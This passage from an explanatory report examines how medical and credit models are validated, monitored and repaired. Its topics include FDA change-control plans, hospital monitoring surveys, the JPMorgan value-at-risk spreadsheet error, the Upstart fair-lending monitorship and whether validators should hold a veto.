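- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The plan is optional. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA advises makers to include only a limited number that they can test.

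The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that uses a drug to highlight possible cancers. The plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers the system catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves alone) stay above a set level. The maker retrains the model and makes it 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so it can release the update without a new submission. A version for a different dose of the drug would need a new submission, because the plan did not mention that change.

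Manufacturers have used such plans for real updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to reach the same preset sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update was no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients.

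A fixed pass mark offers less protection if the maker can keep trying. Suppose a maker tests 20 retrained versions of a model, all slightly too inaccurate, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each.

The FDA sensibly guards against changes that build up from one product to the next. A rival seeking clearance must compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one the maker later changed under its plan.

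Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, writes that all four elements the researchers looked for were publicly reported for 72% of the plans. Those elements were the three parts above and a plan for notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covered a different sample and found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7%).

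Dabek and colleagues see a missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect unidentified barriers. One barrier may be that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes a provider defines in advance, but does not specify how much detail the provider must give, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### How many hospitals check their models

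Most makers of medical AI lock a model once it is on the market, so it stays the same while patients and treatments change. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can't reveal a gradual decline in a model's performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. Hospitals may therefore be the first to have data that shows it.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed an American Hospital Association survey that the US government funded. The association invited every US hospital and asked for answers from the person who knew most about its health technology. In 2024, 2,253 general hospitals outside the federal system responded, or 51%, and the researchers weighted the answers to allow for differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't. About 71%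 used predictive AI within their patient-record systems, up from 66% in 2023. These hospitals reported the following checks:

| Check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share of hospitals with predictive AI that tested all or most of their models had risen from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. But about four in ten did not report monitoring most of their models. Few of these said they did no monitoring. Far more didn't know, which is worrying because the person answering was supposed to be the best-informed at the hospital.

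The survey may overstate how common checks are, because hospitals more interested in technology may have been more likely to respond, and the weights adjust only for features such as size and ownership. It also didn't measure the quality of the checks, so a hospital that compares predictions with outcomes every month may be counted the same as one that looks at a supplier's summary once a year.

A separate analysis of the 2023 survey gave lower figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive AI models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues' totals for that year were 80% and 73%, but these include hospitals that tested only a few models. Their figures for hospitals that tested all or most models were 63% and 44%, so the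 two analyses probably agree.

These surveys count checks but don't measure how fast models decay. Comparing a model's published results from different years is a poor way to find out. The outside tests of Epic's sepsis model, for instance, also differed in their hospitals and definitions of sepsis. A hospital can get a clearer answer by keeping the original version and running it on each later year's patients. If its AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.75 over three years, the hospital can train a new model on recent patients to find out why. If the new model scores 0.80, the old one has decayed. If it also scores 0.75, outcomes have probably become harder to predict, and retraining will not help much.

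A useful model can also appear to decay because it works. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. At first doctors ignore the flags, and all 40 deteriorate. A year later the model flags 100 similar patients, but doctors now trust it and prevent half of the 40 cases, so 20 patients deteriorate. The flags now look half as accurate, and if the hospital retrained the model on these outcomes, it might underestimate the risk for patients like those whom treatment helped.

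### Models that change faster than a review takes

If a model is retrained weekly and its review takes twelve weeks, the validators' report describes a version that is already about three months old. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that rules designed for periodic validation fail in such cases because they assume a model behaves consistently between reviews.

The bank could retrain less often. Suppose a credit model's AUC falls by 0.002 for each month without retraining. With quarterly retraining, the model would be six weeks old on average, and its AUC would be about 0.003 lower than when it was newly trained. That is a small loss in exchange for giving people time to examine the model. The loss might be too large for a fraud model, because criminals can change their methods within days.

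Models that must change quickly are better suited to tests and pass marks that validators set in advance, as for the debt-rescheduling agent. Aldridge and Krawciw also propose monitoring the decisions of automated trading systems continuously. One of their alarms tracks the covariance between the costs a system faces and its decisions, meaning how closely the two move together. It compares a measure based on this covariance with the level at validation. A firm can calculate the covariance from its own records without seeing inside the model. They have demonstrated the alarm only on artificial data. It would detect only changes in a system's behaviour, so a system that was wrong from the start could run for years without setting it off.

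Continuous testing is better than periodic review for faults that a fixed test can catch. If such a fault is equally likely to appear on any day, an annual review will find it six months later on average, while a nightly test can find it the next morning. A bank with good automated tests could reasonably stop repeating them in its periodic reviews.

Nightly tests of a model go out of date. A retrained model may keep passing on 10,000 loans from two years ago while it misjudges this year's borrowers, and developers who see the same results every night will gradually fit the model to those loans. Someone independent has to replace old cases and add cases from new groups of borrowers. That person should also talk to the people who use the model, because the tests may not reveal a change in how it is used. For example, loan officers may start to set interest rates with a score that validators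 approved only for deciding which applications to read first, and every nightly test of the ranking may still pass.

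## What happens when a validator finds a material weakness?

A material weakness is a finding serious enough that the bank must change the model, restrict its use or reject it. A validator may find one before launch, or a nightly test may reveal one years later. In either case, the finding protects people only if someone acts on it, so the bank has to decide who will repair the model, by when, and what to do with the model until then.

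### From record to closure

The model predicted that 20 of the 500 self-employed borrowers would default, but 45 did. The validator records these figures, the likely cause and the test that a repaired model must pass. The test is best written down immediately, because after months of work on a repair, people will be tempted to choose one that the repaired model passes.

The validator then rates the severity of the weakness. The bank expects to lend the self-employed another $10 million a year, so pricing those loans for a 4% default rate costs it about $250,000 a year, or $21,000 a month. The model owner may argue for a lower rating, which would bring a later deadline, but the validator or someone senior to them both should decide.

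One named person, usually the model's owner, becomes responsible for the repair. The PRA expects owners or developers to produce a clear plan for dealing with a model's limitations. The monthly cost of the fault helps set the deadline. If contractors could finish the repair four months sooner for an extra $60,000, the bank would save about $83,000, so it should hire them.

That calculation changes once the bank introduces an interim control, such as raising predictions for the self-employed. The control may remove most of the monthly loss, and with it most of the owner's reason to hurry, so interim controls need their own expiry dates.

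When the developers have finished the repair, the validator retests the model on loans that were not used in the repair. The 10,000 loans that revealed the fault are no longer suitable, because the developers can keep adjusting the model until it passes on them. If the model passes on fresh loans, the validator recommends closing the finding, and the committee that approved the model confirms this. The model's owner should not close the finding, because the owner benefits most from having few open findings.

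If the owner misses the deadline, the finding should go to more senior managers. Reminders are easy to ignore, so it is better for the approval to lapse automatically. The lending system then stops using the score for self-employed applicants the day after the deadline, unless the committee decides otherwise in writing. This means the owner has to ask for more time instead of waiting for the validator to chase them.

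### Seven remedies

The right remedy depends on where the fault lies and how quickly it does harm:

- Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but keeps the model's ranking of borrowers. It suits a model that ranks well but predicts too few defaults across the board.
- Redevelopment changes the data, inputs or design. It suits a fault in the model's structure, but it is slow, and the new version needs a validation of its own.
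- An overlay adjusts the model's output after the calculation. It suits an error that the bank can measure and needs to correct this week.
- A limit on use keeps the model away from tasks it does badly. It suits a score that ranks applicants well but is too poorly calibrated to set interest rates.
- Human review sends certain cases to a person. It works when there are few such cases and the person has information that the model lacks.
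- Suspension takes the model out of use until someone repairs it. The bank needs a fallback, such as the previous credit model or, in place of a faulty chatbot, a fixed letter.
- Rejection ends the model's life. It suits faults that the developers cannot repair without starting again.

### What the rules allow

The American agencies were much firmer about unrepaired models in 2011 than in 2026. The British rules fall somewhere between the two, with far more detail on overlays:

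| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious weakness | No use, or use only under very tight constraints, until resolved | Corrective action "may be warranted" | The bank should consider restrictions, including a ban on specific uses |
| Use before validation is complete | If data are lacking, with other controls; also as a temporary exception | For reasons such as an urgent business need, with suitable controls | As a temporary exception, with an overlay and senior managers' support |
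| Overlays | Allowed, but the bank must justify any claim that they are cautious | One possible response when a model stops performing as expected | Independent review, with criteria for reducing or removing them |

The 2011 text specified what banks should do with a seriously deficient model, while the 2026 text leaves the decision to them. The 2026 text also mentions no deadline for finishing validation when a bank urgently needs to use a model, so the model could still be unvalidated two years later. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested deadlines for exceptions.

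The PRA's broad definition of exceptions includes using a model without approval or validation, using it outside its intended purpose, and continuing to use it after it persistently breaches its performance thresholds. For important models, a bank needs a formal procedure for escalating exceptions and a limit on how much poor performance it will tolerate. An owner therefore can't treat a model that keeps breaching its thresholds as operating normally, even if they explain away each breach.

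Principle 5 of the PRA's statement covers overlays, which it calls post-model adjustments. Reports should present results with and without the overlay, so readers can see how much of an estimate comes from the model. The documentation should set triggers for revalidating and repairing the model if the overlay stays in place too long. If a bank keeps applying overlays for the same limitation, it should consider whether the model's design is flawed.

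Suppose the model predicts a 4% default rate for the self-employed each year, and the bank adds an overlay of five percentage points in the first year, six in the second and eight in the third. By the third year, two-thirds of the bank's estimate comes from the overlay, so the bank learns little about that estimate by validating the model.

Bankers often defend an overlay as cautious. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that such caution can discourage a bank from improving its model and can lead users to discount results they think are too pessimistic. An overlay that raises the predicted default rate also protects the bank against losses but makes it more likely to refuse people who would have repaid.

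### Three repairs for the default model

An overlay is the quickest repair. The bank could raise the average prediction for the self-employed from 4% to 9%, at a cost of about two weeks of staff time, or $6,000. New loans would then have to earn another 2.5 cents on each dollar lent to cover the extra losses. The overlay recovers nothing on loans the bank has already made at fixed rates.

The bank has to decide how to spread the increase across borrowers. Adding five percentage points to each prediction would move a safe shopkeeper from 1% to 6% and a risky one from 20% to 25%. Multiplying each prediction by 2.25 would move them to 2.25% and 45%. Both methods produce the right average, and 45 defaults may be too few to show which is more accurate. Neither changes how borrowers rank within the segment, so the bank would be no better at telling the safe ones from the risky ones.

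The 9% is also uncertain, because with 500 loans the true default rate could plausibly be about 7% to 12%. Two errors had cancelled out, so correcting only one raises the overall forecast from 500 defaults in 10,000 loans to 525. The bank could lower its predictions for the other borrowers to offset the increase, but the error in those predictions may be due to chance. Leaving them alone for a few months is safer for the bank, if slightly unfair to those borrowers.

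The committee should approve the overlay on the validator's advice and set an expiry date for it. The finding should stay open because the model still has the fault.

If the segment is excluded, the model no longer scores self-employed applicants. The bank could stop lending to them, but it would probably give up a profit. If the loans bring in $600,000 a year after funding and running costs but before default losses, and 45 defaults cost $450,000, the bank still makes $150,000.

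Loan officers could assess the 500 applications by hand instead. At two hours each and $75 an hour, this would cost $75,000 a year. The officers could look at a shopkeeper's actual profit, but nobody has tested their judgment on this segment. They may also start using the score again if they can see it, so the bank should hide it.

The bank could make the exclusion permanent and close the finding. Before recommending closure, the validator should send test applications through the live system to confirm that it diverts every self-employed applicant, including those who also have a salaried job. The committee should then sign off the change to the model's approved use.

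Retraining is the only one of the three that could teach the model to tell safe self-employed borrowers from risky ones. If the cause is an income column that records shopkeepers' turnover, the developers must first replace turnover with profit, or the new version will learn the same mistake. Suppose the whole job takes 40 weeks of staff time, at a cost of $120,000, and the new model classifies 100 of the 500 applicants as high-risk. If 25 of those 100 would default, along with 20 of the other 400, refusing the 100 avoids $250,000 of losses but gives up $120,000 of income. The net gain of $130,000 would cover the cost of the repair in about a year.

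A retrained model can have new faults, so the validator needs to test every segment again. The retest also has limited statistical power. If the new model predicted 35 defaults among 500 fresh loans and the true rate was still 9%, the validator would probably see a gap of less than two standard deviations and might accept the model. Outcomes on loans made after the repair take a year to observe, so the validator may have to use older loans that the developers never saw. A validator who had no part in designing the repair should sign off on the retest, and the committee should approve the new version before anyone closes the finding.

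The best course for this bank is probably to apply an overlay now and retrain the model within six months, with loan officers reviewing applications close to the approval threshold until then. The danger is that the overlay works well enough that the bank never retrains the model.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a value-at-risk (VaR) model and left a required repair for later. VaR here is the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. The model covered the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits. The office had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default.

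Positions held by JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The office's own staff had developed a new model that they expected to give a lower VaR. According to the bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank raised its firmwide limit in anticipation of that lower figure, and its Model Review Group approved the model.

The bank's management task force published a fuller account in January 2013. The reviewers had noticed that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, which they thought was prone to error. They told the office to automate the process but approved the model without knowing whether the office could do so in time, and nobody later checked whether it had. The reviewers also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more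 accurate.

The task force found that the office, while over its limit, had pressed the reviewers to hurry. There was some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the operational problems.

One of the spreadsheets measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rose from 1.00% to 1.10%, the spreadsheet calculated a movement of 0.10 / 2.10 = 4.8% instead of 0.10 / 1.05 = 9.5%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every movement and made the portfolio look much less volatile than it was.

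JPMorgan reported the office's VaR for the first quarter of 2012 as $67 million, then restated it as $129 million using the old method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The two models differed in other ways, so the spreadsheet mistake may not explain the whole gap. The positions later lost at least $6.2 billion. The lower figure put the office back under its limit at a time when the limit should have made managers ask questions, though the model did not cause the bad trades. According to Forensic Legibility's summary of the case, market participants and journalists detected the problem, not the bank's risk controls.

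A validator could have found the mistake by checking one row of the spreadsheet with a calculator. Running both models side by side would at least have shown that reported risk was about to fall by half even though the positions had not shrunk. The Federal Reserve and OCC had recommended this comparison nine months earlier, and had warned in the same guidance that spreadsheets and similar tools were "particularly prone to model risk".

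Back-testing would have been slower. In 60 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR about three times. If the true VaR was $129 million and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed $67 million about twelve times. The excess would be clear within a quarter, but the bank would have relied on the model until then.

The repairs became compulsory only on 14 January 2013, when JPMorgan Chase entered into consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC and committed to fixing every issue in them. If the original approval had expired after, say, 30 days without automation, the office would have had to return to the old model or explain the delay to someone senior.

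### The monitor and Upstart

Upstart runs an American lending platform that uses machine learning to predict whether applicants will default or repay early. Its inputs include information about applicants' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns about discrimination. In December 2020, Upstart agreed with them to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, act as independent monitor.

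The monitor's last report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age. But it did find a gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants large enough to require a search for a fairer model. The monitor measured this gap with the same kind of ratio as New York's hiring audits, but used a threshold of 0.90 instead of the usual 0.80.

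The monitor stressed that such a gap is common in credit models and does not by itself prove a breach of the law. As it read the law, a lender also had to consider whether a less discriminatory model would serve its legitimate business needs. The monitor found an alternative that it thought would probably qualify. Upstart had updated its model by the time the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended a method for judging future alternatives instead of recommending the one it had found.

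The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose and still meet Upstart's needs. The monitor estimated a likely range for the existing model's performance and proposed accepting any fairer model whose estimated performance fell within it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference in performance between the two models directly.

Both methods account for uncertainty but can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 on an accuracy measure, with a plausible range of 79.0 to 81.0, and a fairer model scores 79.4. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score falls within that range. But when both models score the same loans, chance affects their results in much the same way, so the estimated difference of 0.6 might have a range of only 0.4 to 0.8. Upstart could then say with confidence that the fairer model is less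 accurate.

Upstart's method is the better way to test whether one model is less accurate than another. But the monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter in practice, which statistical significance does not show. The monitor's own tests gave some support to the view that the difference was too small to matter. An alternative model was "essentially indistinguishable" from the existing one at predicting default alone, though the monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed.

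Upstart argued that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate. It said other lenders might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but it depends on capital from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accurate predictions. The monitor replied that developers choose the existing model because it does best on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will usually do slightly worse. It said a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and its testing could become "window-dressing".

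The monitor's point is persuasive, but its range depends on the number of test loans, which has no bearing on how useful a model is. With four times as many loans, the range in the example would shrink to 79.5–80.5, and the alternative that scored 79.4 would fail although it was no less useful. It would be better to agree on a tolerance in advance, stated in money. The monitor describes lenders that do something similar. A lender that would not rebuild a model after a 5% drop in performance can hardly call the same drop unacceptable when it comes with fairer lending.

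Upstart declined this recommendation but adopted nearly all the monitor's others, including tests before every model update and the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It also developed a new search method. Citing cost, it planned to use that method to reduce gaps in approval rates only where the ratio was below 0.80, and to use a more traditional method between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart, and the dispute was still unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

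The number of recommendations a company adopts is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's influence. Upstart is more likely to notice a disparity with its new tests, but whether it then changes the model depends largely on the standard it rejected.

### Should validators have a veto?

If Upstart's monitor had held a veto, the company would have had to adopt the monitor's standard or stop using the model. A validator who can only advise may correctly identify a serious fault and still be unable to stop the model from launching. A veto also means the model's owner must persuade the validator instead of waiting for a committee to overrule the objection.

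The JPMorgan case is a reason not to expect too much from a veto. The bank's reviewers could have refused approval, but they gave it. A veto gives people who want a model approved a reason to pressure the validator, and a validator who fears for their career may call a serious fault minor to avoid using it. JPMorgan's reviewers needed protection from the office and a reason to follow up at least as much as they needed formal power.

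Giving validators a veto can also make them too cautious, much as fear of blame can lead FDA officials to ask for another study. And a model's owner can tell the board that the validators approved it, which blurs the owner's responsibility for how it performs.

The choice depends partly on how good managers are at spotting a validator's mistakes. Suppose launching a faulty model costs $1 million on average, and blocking a sound one costs $300,000. Managers who overrule a mistaken objection save $300,000, while those who overrule a correct one lose $1 million. If p is the share of their overrulings that are right, the power to overrule is worth having only if

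p × $300,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,000, so p > 0.77

Overruling validators benefits the bank only if managers are right more than 77% of the time. If they overrule eight objections and are right about four, the bank would have done better to accept all eight. If they overrule five and are right about four, it gains a little. Managers with a bonus at stake probably fall short of 77% more often than they think. For a minor model, where a fault might cost less than a delay, the bank could benefit even if managers were wrong most of the time.

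Bank supervisors have mostly given validators a role somewhere between advising and holding a veto. The PRA leaves approval to someone other than the validator, and the 2011 American guidance let risk-control staff restrict a model's use. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC said that people who provide effective challenge need the standing and influence "to effect any change". Taken literally, that is close to a veto, but banks can depart from the guidance without criticism.

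A temporary veto seems the best arrangement for material weaknesses. The validator could block a launch, or restrict a model already in use, for up to 30 days. Only a committee without a majority from the business could lift the veto sooner, and it would have to record its reasons and set a date for the repair. The validator could then prevent immediate harm before the dispute was settled, without one person's mistake depriving the bank of a useful model for a year. For minor findings, advice is enough. METR's objections led Anthropic to revise some of its reports, although METR had no power to compel it.

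Good data on overdue and repeated findings would help to test this, but the American and British guidance contains none, and banks seldom publish their own. A bank could compare how often faults return after managers overrule a validator and after they follow the validator's advice. Managers probably overrule validators more often on difficult cases, so the comparison would have to account for difficulty.

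A bank can lower its reported share of overdue findings by extending deadlines. Suppose it has 40 open findings and reports that 4, or 10%, are overdue. If managers have extended the deadlines of another 10 that would otherwise be late, then 14, or 35%, have missed their original date. The board should therefore ask for both numbers, along with the age of every overlay and the number of faults that reappear after closure. A bank with few overdue findings but many repeats is probably closing findings before anyone has fixed the cause.
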